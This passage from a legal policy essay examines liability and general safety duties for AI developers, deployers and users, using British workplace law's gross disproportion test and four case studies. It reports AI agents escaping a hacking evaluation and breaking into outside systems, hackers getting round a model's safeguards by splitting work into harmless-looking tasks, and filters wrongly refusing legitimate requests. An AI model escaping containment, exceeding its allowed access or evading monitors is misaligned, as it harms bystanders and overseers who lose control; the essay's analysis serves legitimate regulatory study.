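Liability would be joint and several, as in the product liability bill, but only among the frontier developers that contributed to the model, such as one company that trained a base model and another that improved it before the disaster. Deployers, users, cloud companies and universities would owe nothing under this bill, though they could still face claims under other laws. A developer that published an open-weight model would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release, including those caused by versions that other people altered.

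The bill counts a harm as catastrophic if it kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or destroys more than $1 billion of property. Deaths can add up over twelve months and across all of one developer's models, so the bill might cover more everyday harm than its title suggests. If letters with wrong doses killed 100 patients in a year at hospitals across the country, the developer might have to compensate all their families, even if a nurse at each hospital could have caught the mistake. The bill would give the families nothing if the letters killed 99. A family would also have to discover the other deaths before it could sue under the bill, and the developer might be the only one with enough information to connect them.

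### European and British liability law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, does not limit liability to catastrophic harm. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Someone who suffers injury, damage to property or medically recognised psychological harm has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A court can presume a defect if the maker refuses to disclose relevant evidence, and can ease the claimant's burden further when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Makers of components can be liable too, which probably includes the developer of a model inside someone else's product. A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control can also be liable.

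This is a good remedy for the patient with the wrong dose, if she can show that the letter tool was less safe than people are entitled to expect, but it doesn't help Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's models compromised in July. Only individuals can claim under the directive, and a maker can defend itself by proving that it never put the product on the market, as a developer might argue about a model still in testing.

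The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 to help people with fault-based claims. It would have let courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a firm's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. After the summer's incidents with AI agents, several members of the European Parliament, including Voss and the Italian Brando Benifei, pointed to gaps in the law, and by October there were new calls for AI liability legislation. Jahangir's guests described the concern as being about people and European businesses that suffer when big companies run dangerous experiments. A revived directive that only eased the burden of proof would help those people and businesses sue, but it would not stop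 the experiments.

Britain has so far relied on its existing law. In January 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and judges that issues opinions on how English law applies to new technology, published a draft statement on liability for AI harms. The taskforce concluded that an AI system is not a legal person and can't be liable, and that courts can apply the ordinary law of contract and negligence to the people who develop and use it. The statement doesn't bind any court, but judges adopted the taskforce's 2019 statement on cryptoassets.

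Replacing a nurse with an AI agent may make it harder for an injured patient to win a claim. If a nurse carelessly ranks a woman with a heart attack as a minor case, the hospital is liable as the nurse's employer. An AI agent can't be negligent in law, so if it made the same mistake, the woman would have to show that somebody was at fault in building, choosing or supervising it. Strict liability would solve this problem, but a general duty by itself would not.

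### Firms that cannot pay

Shavell's 1984 article also explained when liability fails. A firm has too little reason to prevent harm if it can't pay for all of it or expects to escape a lawsuit. Both conditions are common in AI. For example, the family of the woman with the heart attack may never learn that software put her at the back of the queue.

Suppose a small company with $200 million in assets runs a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $2 billion of harm. A safeguard costing $500,000 a year would remove 90% of that risk. It would prevent $1.8 million of expected harm a year, so the company ought to buy it. But the company can't lose more than its $200 million, so the safeguard reduces its own expected losses by only $180,000 a year, and strict liability gives it no reason to buy it. A regulator enforcing a general duty could require the safeguard. A specific rule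 could too, but only if someone had anticipated the need for it.

Courts could correct part of this by making firms pay more for smaller accidents. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts award punitive damages when an accident could easily have become a much larger, uninsurable one. That would give a developer a reason to prevent near-disasters, for which it could still pay, but courts could award these damages only after a smaller accident had happened.

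Shavell's argument from knowledge also counts less against a general duty than against detailed rules. A rule-maker has to know which precautions work. Under a general duty the firm chooses the precautions, as it would under strict liability, and the regulator only needs to know enough to challenge the choice. The duty is weaker against dangers that nobody could have known about, because no precaution against them was practicable. Strict liability at least moves the resulting loss from the victim to the developer.

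Britain uses both compulsory insurance and a general safety duty in the workplace. A 1969 Act required most employers to insure themselves against claims by injured employees, and Parliament kept that requirement when it created the general duty five years later. Insurance for AI developers could work the same way for ordinary harms. The strict liability bill doesn't require any insurance, however, and the Future of Life Institute's own summary describes a single failure that no insurer could absorb. Insurers would therefore cap their cover, and for harm above the cap, victims would depend on the precautions the law had required the developer to take.

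## Four harms followed along the supply chain

Whoever holds a safety duty has to be able to discover a danger and act on it. In a supply chain, one firm often discovers the danger and a different firm has the power to act. How far apart those firms are in the chain depends on the harm, so the best way to test the rival positions is to follow particular harms along it.

### What each organisation can see

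Most regulation binds the organisation that uses a system. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, asked how well this works when the system acts on its own. They looked at British rules on online platforms, data protection law, British financial regulation and the EU AI Act. In their account, the developer knows a model's limitations but not what people will do with it. The deployer adapts the model to a particular trade, but is often a smaller company with less technical skill. The user knows exactly what the system is for, and may never hear about failures that the others have found. (Microsoft funded the research, though its conclusion that suppliers need more regulation hardly favours Microsoft.)

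They give three reasons why a user might not know about a risk. The supplier may keep the information confidential, the supplier may not have noticed the danger, or the danger may come from a combination of parts that are each harmless alone, as when the triage agent's new model asked fewer questions. A duty to share information would deal with the confidential test results but not with a danger that nobody has noticed, and a bad combination shows up only when somebody tests the finished system.

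Reed and colleagues conclude that users carry "regulatory liability for risks they cannot understand or control". They would leave primary responsibility with the user but also regulate suppliers according to each one's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. This closely resembles the Australian rule about capacity to influence and control.

British financial regulation already works this way to some extent. A bank that outsources its computing must make sure the supplier discloses serious problems and gives the regulator access to data and premises. Cloud companies responded by offering special contract terms to financial firms. But banks are valuable customers whose regulator requires these terms, and the contracts don't protect people who aren't parties to them.

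In 2023 Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh coined the term "accountability horizon" for the limit on what each firm can see. A firm usually knows its direct suppliers and customers but little about anyone beyond them. *Position is Power* (2025) applies the idea to system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before the user types anything. Each organisation in the chain can add instructions but sees only its own. Suppose the developer instructs the model to keep its answers short, while the software firm instructs it to list every side effect of a drug. If a patient's letter then omits a warning, the software firm can't see the developer's instruction that may have caused the omission.

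Tracing a fault backwards is also hard because different causes can produce the same output, so you can't tell from a bad answer which company's contribution was at fault (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025, *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*).

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to map the whole chain from public documents. They started with 36 model developers, collected more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and similar pages, and used a language model to extract the relationships. Of the 50 relationships they checked by hand, 45 were right in every detail, one had a wrong label, and four had sources that were no longer available. The map includes about 9,700 organisations, and Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are the best connected. Among companies with model-related ties, the top tenth account for 85% of those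 ties.

This helps the case for a duty on developers, since a precaution at one of these firms reaches many others. But the figures count relationships rather than sales, and a search that starts from developers will find most about developers. Some of the connections on the map are indirect. For example, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is listed as getting access to OpenAI's models through a Microsoft licence. The map leaves out private deals, so a regulator reconstructing a chain after an accident would need the power to demand contracts and logs.

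Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reached a firmer conclusion about Britain after more than a year of hearings. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee complains that AI developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to deployers, who have fewer resources and are worse placed to prevent harm. It wants responsibility to sit with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. According to UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI* (2026), the laws that could apply to AI do so mainly when it is deployed, and regulators can neither test a system before its release nor stop it.

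The committee recommended an AI bill with a single regulator and due diligence duties along the whole supply chain, depending on each firm's role and the seriousness of the risk. These duties would apply to high-risk systems, with the EU AI Act as a possible starting point (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law*). Simple administrative tools would face lighter rules. The software that drafts a hospital's discharge letters could easily pass for a simple administrative tool, so the committee's duties might not cover the wrong dose of blood thinner, which a general duty would cover.

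### A companion chatbot and a child

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app where users create fictional characters and chat with them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, alleging that the chatbots had drawn him into a dependent and sexualised relationship and that the app had done nothing to get him help when he wrote about suicide. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders that August.

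In May 2025 the judge, Anne Conway, refused to dismiss most of the case. She allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product in claims about its design, but not in claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also let claims against Google continue, including one that Google had supplied a component of the product. In January 2026 both companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no court decided what either company should have done.

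Character.AI was by far the best placed to notice the danger because it had access to the conversations, while a parent could see only a teenager looking at a phone. It also set the filters and decided who could open an account. Hopkins and colleagues say that companies in this position heavily influence how people use the underlying model.

Some of the precautions look cheap. Suppose an app has 20 million users who each send 300 messages a month, and a small model reads about 200 tokens (word fragments) per message to look for signs of suicidal thinking. At an assumed price of five cents per million tokens, reading the resulting 1.2 trillion tokens would cost $60,000 a month. Staff to deal with the alerts would cost far more, and age checks would drive away some adults. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats, so even the most drastic precaution was possible.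 The company filed for bankruptcy the following October, and it is hard to separate the cost of losing young users from the cost of the lawsuits.

The upstream developer matters more when the app runs on another company's model. In August 2025, after the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI over his death, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A small firm building a companion app on that model would need to know this, because its customers talk for hours, but it would struggle to discover the problem on its own before something went wrong.

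Since January 2026, California has required companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children that they are talking to a machine. Injured users can sue. Australia's new online safety law will also cover AI chatbots. Britain's Online Safety Act fits chatbots less well because, as Reed and colleagues explain, it covers content that a user generates, uploads or shares on a service and that other users may encounter. Ofcom, the regulator, has said that this can include chatbots that users create and share. Character.AI's user-made characters might therefore come under the Act, while a character that the company wrote and offered in a private chat might not, even though the risk to the child would be the same.

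A general duty would remove that distinction, and with it the argument over whether a homework helper counts as a companion when a lonely child confides in it. It would also apply before anyone died, as the British duty applied to the Science Museum's cooling towers before anyone fell ill. Most of the duty would fall on whoever ran the app, including anyone who bought it from a bankrupt owner. The developer would have to warn its customers about long conversations and could refuse to supply a companion app that didn't check ages.

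### Misuse of a model on the developer's own computers

Early in 2026 Ofcom was investigating the social network X over sexualised images of real people that users had made with the chatbot Grok. Reed and colleagues use the investigation to show the limits of the law. Ofcom could ask whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risk of people encountering illegal images on its platform, but it had no power to investigate how the standalone Grok service created them. The images could be identical, and the victim might care very little which app had made them.

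Image misuse is relatively easy to detect because the request usually reveals the purpose, but hacking is harder. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and demand ransoms. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which the company published that November, describes hackers it linked to the Chinese state. They got around the company's safeguards partly by splitting the work into small tasks that looked harmless one at a time. Anthropic caught them because it could see the pattern across their accounts, whereas the victims could see only an intruder.

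That advantage weakens when another company sells access to the model. Cen and colleagues report that OpenAI supplies its models through Google's cloud as well as Microsoft's. If the cloud company holds the logs and has promised its customers privacy, the developer may know what an attack looks like but have no way to look for one. A duty to consult would help here by making the two companies settle who watches for misuse and how they will alert each other.

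The main drawback of monitoring is probably that it interrupts legitimate work. If a developer answers a billion requests a day and its filter wrongly blocks one in a thousand, it refuses a million legitimate requests daily, including some from hospital staff testing their own defences. But the developer has to build the filter only once, whereas 17 organisations and the thousands that might be next would each have to strengthen their own defences.

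The EU already binds the developers of the most capable models, so a general duty would add fairly little there. It would add much more in California, where SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Seventeen extortions fall far below that threshold, although a ransom attack on an emergency service can kill someone.

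British workplace law gives little weight to a developer's objection that someone else committed the crime, since HSE expects employers to protect shop staff against robbers. A stronger objection is that section 3 of the British Act protects only health and safety, so it could cover an attack that shuts down an emergency ward but not the theft of a company's customer list. Hackers would ignore a safety duty as they ignore the criminal law, but the duty would require honest users to keep thieves out of their accounts.

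### An open-weight model that someone alters

When Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022, anyone could download it and train it further. The next year the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, reported that offenders were making such images with openly available models. Some had trained the models further on pictures of known victims. Because the offenders ran the models on their own computers, no company could see what they were doing or cut them off.

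The developer's best opportunity to prevent harm comes before release. Stability AI filtered adult images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which came out in November 2022. Users complained about the quality of its pictures of people, and within weeks the company released a version with a looser filter. The precaution had made the product worse while rivals were giving theirs away.

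Filtering might have fewer drawbacks for text. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed material related to biological weapons from a small language model's training data. This added less than 1% to the computation and did not noticeably harm the model's other abilities. The model also resisted prolonged attempts to train the knowledge back in, far better than models given safeguards after training. It could still use dangerous information that someone included in a prompt. The result may not carry over to a much larger model, or to hacking, where the same skill that finds a flaw also helps to fix it.

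A developer can do little after releasing a model. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory recommended that sites stop distributing versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures. Runway, the company that had published version 1.5, removed it from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in August 2024, almost two years after release. By then people had made many copies.

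The hosting sites also have some control. Cen and colleagues cite an analysis of two million models on Hugging Face. At an assumed $5 each, testing all of them once would cost $10 million, which seems excessive when hardly anyone downloads most of them. A more thorough $100 test of the 5,000 most popular altered models would cost $500,000. The site knows who uploaded a model, how they described it and how many people have downloaded it, though it can't see what those people do with it.

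A duty based on control would cover the businesses that escape the EU's one-third computation test, but it might still miss hobbyists working at home. Section 3 of the British Act binds only employers and some self-employed people, and lawmakers would have good reason to hesitate before requiring every amateur programmer to write a risk assessment.

A general duty would therefore mostly affect the decision to publish. The developer would have to test how the model behaves once somebody removes the safeguards, and then show that publishing it was still reasonable. Section 6 of the British Act also requires later warnings, but these would be of limited use because the people most likely to cause harm would welcome the information.

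Foreign developers are a large gap in any such scheme. A British or Australian regulator can hardly prosecute a Chinese company for putting a file on the internet. The importer rule in section 6 suggests a partial answer, in which a firm that built a foreign model into a product for sale in Britain could be held responsible for the testing the foreign developer should have done. Nobody would have that responsibility when individuals downloaded the model directly.

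### A model that escaped during testing

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them in a closed environment with some safeguards switched off to measure their full capabilities. The models escaped and, working as agents, broke into OpenAI's own research systems and then those of Hugging Face. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged its role on 21 July, the week after Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

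Hugging Face was a bystander rather than a user of the models under test, and no contract about the tests could have protected it. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" by OpenAI, according to *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026).

In a technical report that August, OpenAI called the models' actions unintended and a by-product of their attempts to solve the test. An unreleased research model was responsible for much of the activity. There had been warnings. Agents had passed messages to each other through an internal system in May and compromised the same system in early July, causing an outage. OpenAI also said that the monitoring it uses for its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) announced plans to strengthen the company's security, monitoring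 and alignment work.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that:

- hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days and was "entirely foreseeable";
- OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped;
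- the company had misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of such tests;
- its agents also attacked other targets, including foreign government databases of health information;
- it has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and has refused to give investigators full details.

The two sides agree on much of what happened and disagree mainly about blame. They also seem to differ about how OpenAI found out. OpenAI's technical report describes the company detecting and investigating the unexpected behaviour, while the complaint alleges that, by OpenAI's own admission, it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face days later. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that evaluators have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they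 test, or on written instructions to restrain them. If so, OpenAI may have been following the custom of its trade, but EGS still had a case to answer despite following the custom of its own.

The complaint cites two old and broad California laws. The unfair competition law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law lets officials act against a condition that harms a whole community. Lawyers have used nuisance law against polluters for centuries. Bonta is therefore already using something like a general duty, but no court has decided whether badly contained software tests amount to a nuisance, so a developer could not have looked up the answer beforehand.

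SB 53 is unusual in covering internal use. The largest developers must explain in their published frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of their own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send regular summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services. But a loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but only when this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face, in which nobody was hurt, may fall outside both categories.

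Reed and colleagues explain that the EU AI Act regulates making a system available, placing it on the market and putting it into service. The Act excludes earlier research, testing and development, except for tests in real-world conditions. The drafters presumably had in mind planned trials, such as testing a robot on a public street, and not a test that reached the outside world by accident.

A duty like section 3 of the British Act would apply without any argument about release, because testing models is part of running an AI company. The outage in early July could have justified an improvement notice before the agents reached Hugging Face, if someone had told the regulator about it.

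But section 3 protects people's health and safety, and Hugging Face suffered damage to its computer systems. A prosecutor could argue that agents loose on the internet might have disrupted a hospital, and the alleged attacks on health databases would support that argument. Without an injury, though, the prosecutor would have to identify that risk and prove it. An AI duty copied word for word from workplace law would therefore cover the testing but probably not the harm. Lawmakers would have to add serious damage to property and computer systems, and define "serious" carefully, or every software bug that corrupted a customer's files could become a crime.

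British law would also shift the burden of proof. Bonta has to establish what OpenAI did wrong, and he complains that OpenAI won't give him the records. Under section 40 of the British Act, once he had proved that the tests exposed people to risk, OpenAI would have to show that it could not reasonably have done more, and it would need those records to do so. That looks difficult, because the company has said that monitoring it already owned would have caught the problem. Measuring what a model can do may require switching off its refusals, but it doesn't obviously require leaving the test unmonitored. If a monitor cost a tenth as much to run as the agents, a $200,000 test would cost $220,000.

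Reed and colleagues warn, however, that close monitoring gives a regulator the evidence to hold a company liable, while a company that barely looks can plausibly say it didn't know. OpenAI's count of more than 80 incidents is now an allegation in a lawsuit, and another developer's lawyers may advise it to keep no count. A duty to reduce risk makes ignorance a poor defence, but the regulator still has to find out about the harm. Britain's data protection regulator considers self-reporting when it sets penalties, and an AI regulator would probably need to do the same.

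### How the duty would divide

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) warned that the "differing but overlapping obligations" along these chains make a single framework difficult. A duty that follows control is one way to manage this, because the same rule places different burdens in different cases. In three of these four harms, most of the burden falls on the developer. That pattern partly reflects which harms attract lawsuits and headlines. Much more of the burden would fall on the user in cases like the Sydney warehouse's work targets or the hospital's triage queue.

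| Harm | Developer | Deployer, cloud company or host | User | What a general duty would add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot harms a child | Warn customers how the model behaves in long conversations; refuse apps that don't check ages | **Main duty.** Detect distress, check ages, limit use | Nothing for families; a school that supplies the app must supervise it | Precautions before a death, whatever the product is called |
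| Misuse of a hosted model | **Main duty.** Watch whole accounts, refuse requests, cut off customers, alert victims | Keep logs and pass on signs of misuse | Honest users guard their accounts; the criminal law deals with the rest | Cover for harms below the catastrophic thresholds |
| Altered open-weight model | **Main duty, before release.** Filter training data, test without safeguards, decide whether to publish | Hosts test popular versions; firms test what they build and sell | Businesses answer for their own alterations; hobbyists probably owe nothing | A legal test for the decision to publish, but little control afterwards |
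| Escape during testing | **Nearly the whole duty.** Contain and monitor the test, act on early warnings, alert outsiders | Nothing, unless hired to run or host the test | Nothing | Cover before release, if the duty also protects property and computer systems |

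## The gross disproportion test, with numbers

For all four harms, the duty-holder would have to keep adding precautions until the cost of the next one was grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The rule comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a lawsuit over a death in a Welsh coal mine, and the calculations depend on figures that British regulators have added since.

### The death at Marine Colliery

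Joseph Edwards was a timberman at Marine Colliery, one of the men who propped up the tunnels. He was walking along an underground roadway when a large mass of material fell from the side and killed him. The side was hard fireclay, and the National Coal Board had not lined it or supported it with timber. A fossilised tree lay behind the surface. Miners call this kind of flaw a glassy slant because it is slippery and does not bind to the rock around it.

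The Coal Mines Act 1911 required a mine's owner to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure, unless the owner could prove that this was not reasonably practicable. The Board argued that the side had looked strong and that nothing had revealed the flaw. It also argued that if it had to support this roadway, it would have to support every roadway in every mine, which would cost far too much.

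The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in 1949. The Board had to support only the roadways that needed support. To identify them, it would have had to compare the danger in each roadway with the cost of supporting it, which it had never done.

Lord Justice Asquith described the comparison as a pair of scales, with the risk on one side and the "sacrifice" needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble, on the other. The owner had a defence only if the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk. He added that the owner must do this weighing before the accident, so a court considers the danger as it stood beforehand.

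### The test as a formula

Safety engineers turn Asquith's scales into arithmetic. The duty-holder must take a precaution unless

C > F × Δp × L

where C is the cost of the precaution, Δp is the fall in the probability of harm, L is the size of the loss, and F is the disproportion factor. Multiplying Δp by L gives the value of the risk reduction, and F says how many times that value the duty-holder must be willing to spend. Once a firm has taken every precaution that the formula requires, engineers call the remaining risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

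American negligence law has a formula like the British one, but with F set at 1. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge loaded with flour broke loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sank. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, and someone on board could probably have saved it. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is careless to skip a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss.

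Suppose a chemical store has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a fire that would do £20 million of harm to its workers. Sprinklers would cut the chance to 1 in 10,000. That is a reduction of 0.0009, so they would prevent an expected £18,000 of harm a year. If they cost £50,000 a year, the owner doesn't have to install them under the Hand formula. With a disproportion factor of 3, the owner must install them because the spending limit rises to £54,000 a year.

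A factor above 1 makes sense because the owner saves the money while the workers run the risk, and because the owner usually makes the estimates. A factor of 3 leaves the workers protected even if the owner has underestimated the danger by two thirds.

### HSE's figures

Asquith gave no number for F, and HSE says the courts have never given authoritative guidance on what makes a cost grossly disproportionate. HSE has no formula either and expects inspectors to judge case by case. Its nuclear inspectors started from figures that HSE gave to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station in 1987. These were a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. Inspectors of chemical plants and other major hazards used similar figures.

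The choice of factor within this range can determine whether a precaution is required. In the earlier example of the model that confuses units, once the developer had acted, a clinic's own dose check cost 3.3 times the harm it would prevent. The clinic would have to run the check under a factor of 10 but not under a factor of 2.

The formula also needs a price for harm. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, puts the cost of a workplace death at £2,264,000. About £1,694,000 of this is for the loss of life itself, and the other £570,000 covers things like lost output and legal costs. An injury that keeps someone off work for a week or more costs £45,600 on average, and a lesser injury £1,300.

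Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Health and wellbeing approaches* (2026) explains that a figure like £1.7 million measures the value people place on small reductions in risk across a population. It is not the value of a particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay £17 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay £1.7 million to prevent one death on average.

HSE also estimates that a workplace death costs the employer only £111,200, about a twentieth of the total. An employer that considered only its own losses would therefore spend far too little on safety, even by a test with no disproportion factor.

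### A plant explosion

HSE's published checklist for cost-benefit analysis uses the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340 more. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. The question is how much the firm should spend to remove the risk completely.

For the deaths, HSE multiplies 20 by £1,336,800, its value for a death at the time, then by 1/100,000 and by 25 years. It does the same for each kind of injury:

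| Harm | People | Value per person | Value of removing the risk for 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | 360 | | £9,283 |

HSE thinks a factor above 10 is unlikely, so spending up to about £93,000 might be reasonably practicable. A firm that wanted to use a lower factor would have to justify it. With the current value for a death and the old values for injuries, the total would rise to about £13,900 and the limit to about £139,000.

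This limit, which may seem low for protecting 360 people, depends almost entirely on the probability of an explosion. If the true chance were 1 in 1,000 a year, the limit would be £9.3 million. HSE therefore wants firms to rerun their calculations with different assumptions, particularly when they use the result to argue that they need not do more.

The example also leaves out some of HSE's general principles. Under these, a firm counts the evacuations and food bans that a precaution would avoid, and can subtract its own savings from the cost. It also discounts future benefits, because people prefer to have them sooner. The effective discount rate is 1.5% a year for safety benefits and 3.5% for costs, because people value safety more as they get richer. Discounting at 1.5% would reduce the £9,283 by about a sixth.

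### Risks too high or too low to weigh

Regulators do not rely on the formula alone at every level of risk. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three regions. In the top region, a risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits, except in unusual circumstances. In the middle region, it is tolerable if the duty-holder has made it as low as reasonably practicable. In the bottom region, it is "broadly acceptable", and regulators do not usually press for further reductions.

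HSE sets the upper limit at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death each year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. Below one in a million a year, the risk is broadly acceptable for both groups. An accident that could kill 50 or more people at once has a separate limit of 1 in 5,000 a year. Accidents killed 124 British workers in 2024/25, about 1 in 270,000, so the average worker's risk is far below the limit.

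These limits can become much more specific rules. The nuclear industry's standard assumption is that one sievert of radiation, a very large dose, adds 5 percentage points to a person's chance of a fatal cancer. An annual risk of one in a million therefore corresponds to 0.02 millisieverts a year, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation uses as its target for people living near a nuclear site. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), an independent report to the British government, argues that this is absurdly low. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures, and one transatlantic flight adds 0.08.

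In principle, inspectors use the target only to decide when to stop asking for more precautions. The taskforce found that, in practice, firms and regulators treat it as a level every site must reach. But the law still requires a firm to take any further precaution that is cheap enough to be reasonably practicable, even when the risk is already below the target of one in a million.

### Good practice first and cost last

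Most firms never do this arithmetic. HSE expects them to start with established good practice, such as an approved code, and where that fits the situation the decision is straightforward. Cost-benefit analysis is for cases where good practice doesn't exist, is out of date or doesn't fit. A firm can't use the analysis to undermine an existing standard or as its only argument that it has done enough.

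Starting from good practice can cause problems when inspectors borrow it from a plant that isn't comparable. The taskforce gives the example of a proven Japanese reactor design that Hitachi-GE submitted for British approval. Some inspectors objected to how high the design lifted spent fuel, citing a 30-centimetre limit from Sizewell B, a different type of reactor. One proposed solution was a 230-metre ramp, which would have meant redesigning the whole site. The regulator accepted the original design after a lot of delay and expense. Wangmo (2026) reports in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that the Office for Nuclear Regulation has since published a policy stressing that good practice is a regulatory concept that the law doesn't prescribe.

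In Australia the order of the inquiry is part of the statute. Section 18 of the model Work Health and Safety Act, which the government followed in its draft online safety bill, puts cost last. Take a bakery with a large dough mixer that has no guard over the bowl. Before it could consider the cost of a guard, the bakery would have to weigh:

- how likely it is that a worker will reach in while the mixer is turning;
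- how bad the injury would be, which could easily mean a lost arm;
- what the bakery knows, or ought reasonably to know, about the danger and the ways to reduce it;
- whether suitable precautions are available, such as a lid that stops the motor when someone lifts it.

The order stops an owner from starting with the budget and then working out how dangerous the mixer can be. A court is unlikely to accept that a £2,000 lid was too expensive when the alternative was a lost arm.

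As in Britain, the duty-holder's wealth doesn't count in the calculation, so a bakery that can't afford the lid has to stop using the mixer. But size can still affect the result, because a chain with 300 mixers may pay less per lid and needs only one safety study for all of them.

### Judging by the knowledge of the time

Section 18 refers to what was reasonably able to be done "at a particular time". British courts have had to decide how far the same is true of older statutes. Mrs Baker worked in a knitting factory in Nottinghamshire from 1971 to 1989, in noise of 85 to 90 decibels, and lost some of her hearing. Her employer had kept to the 90-decibel limit recommended in an official code of practice from 1972. She sued under the Factories Act 1961, which required a workplace to be safe so far as was reasonably practicable.

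The Court of Appeal found for her. Lady Justice Smith held that "what is objectively unsafe cannot change with time", so a factory that deafened someone was unsafe whatever experts in the 1970s thought of noise at 85 decibels. On this view, employers should have acted from January 1978.

In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), the UK Supreme Court reversed that decision by three votes to two. Lord Mance's leading judgment traced what officials had known about noise. In 1963 a government committee thought the evidence too thin for legislation. In 1972 the Robens committee thought the time was "ripe" for it, and the first British regulations to protect factory workers from noise followed in 1974. They covered only woodworking and also used 90 decibels. A draft European directive in 1986 and a British consultation in 1988 first pointed employers towards a lower limit.

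The majority concluded that both "safe" and "reasonably practicable" depend on the general knowledge and standards of the time. An employer has to keep up to date, but courts should be slow to blame one "for not ploughing a lone furrow". Jacklin (2020), in *Baker v Quantum [2011] UKSC 17* notes that the trial judge was entitled to allow an employer two years to provide protection after it ought to have known of the danger. The two dissenting judges, Lord Kerr and Lord Clarke, thought the code and other material available by 1976 should have warned employers that some workers would be harmed by noise below 90 decibels.

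The decision is fairly generous to a firm that follows official guidance, even if the guidance later proves wrong, but less so to a firm with better information. The Supreme Court restored the trial judge's ruling, which had held two larger employers to an earlier date because they understood the danger sooner than the rest of the industry.

### The British government's plan to redefine the test

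*Baker* also cast doubt on the disproportion factor itself. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, quotes the judgment's comment that gross disproportion was "an unjustified gloss" on the statute's words. If so, the employer would have to weigh risk against cost without favouring safety. HSE's guidance to its inspectors still requires gross disproportion, and until recently the comment had little practical effect.

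That may now change, because the taskforce recommended in November 2025 that ministers replace gross disproportion with a test of what is "proportionate". According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026), the new test would take into account the nature of the hazard, the likelihood and scale of the harm, the cost and difficulty of the precaution, official guidance, and whether the precaution might prevent a desirable activity. The last factor is new. Under the current test, an inspector doesn't count the carbon that a nuclear power station would save by opening sooner. Nail's law firm, Burges Salmon, had proposed almost the same test to the taskforce.

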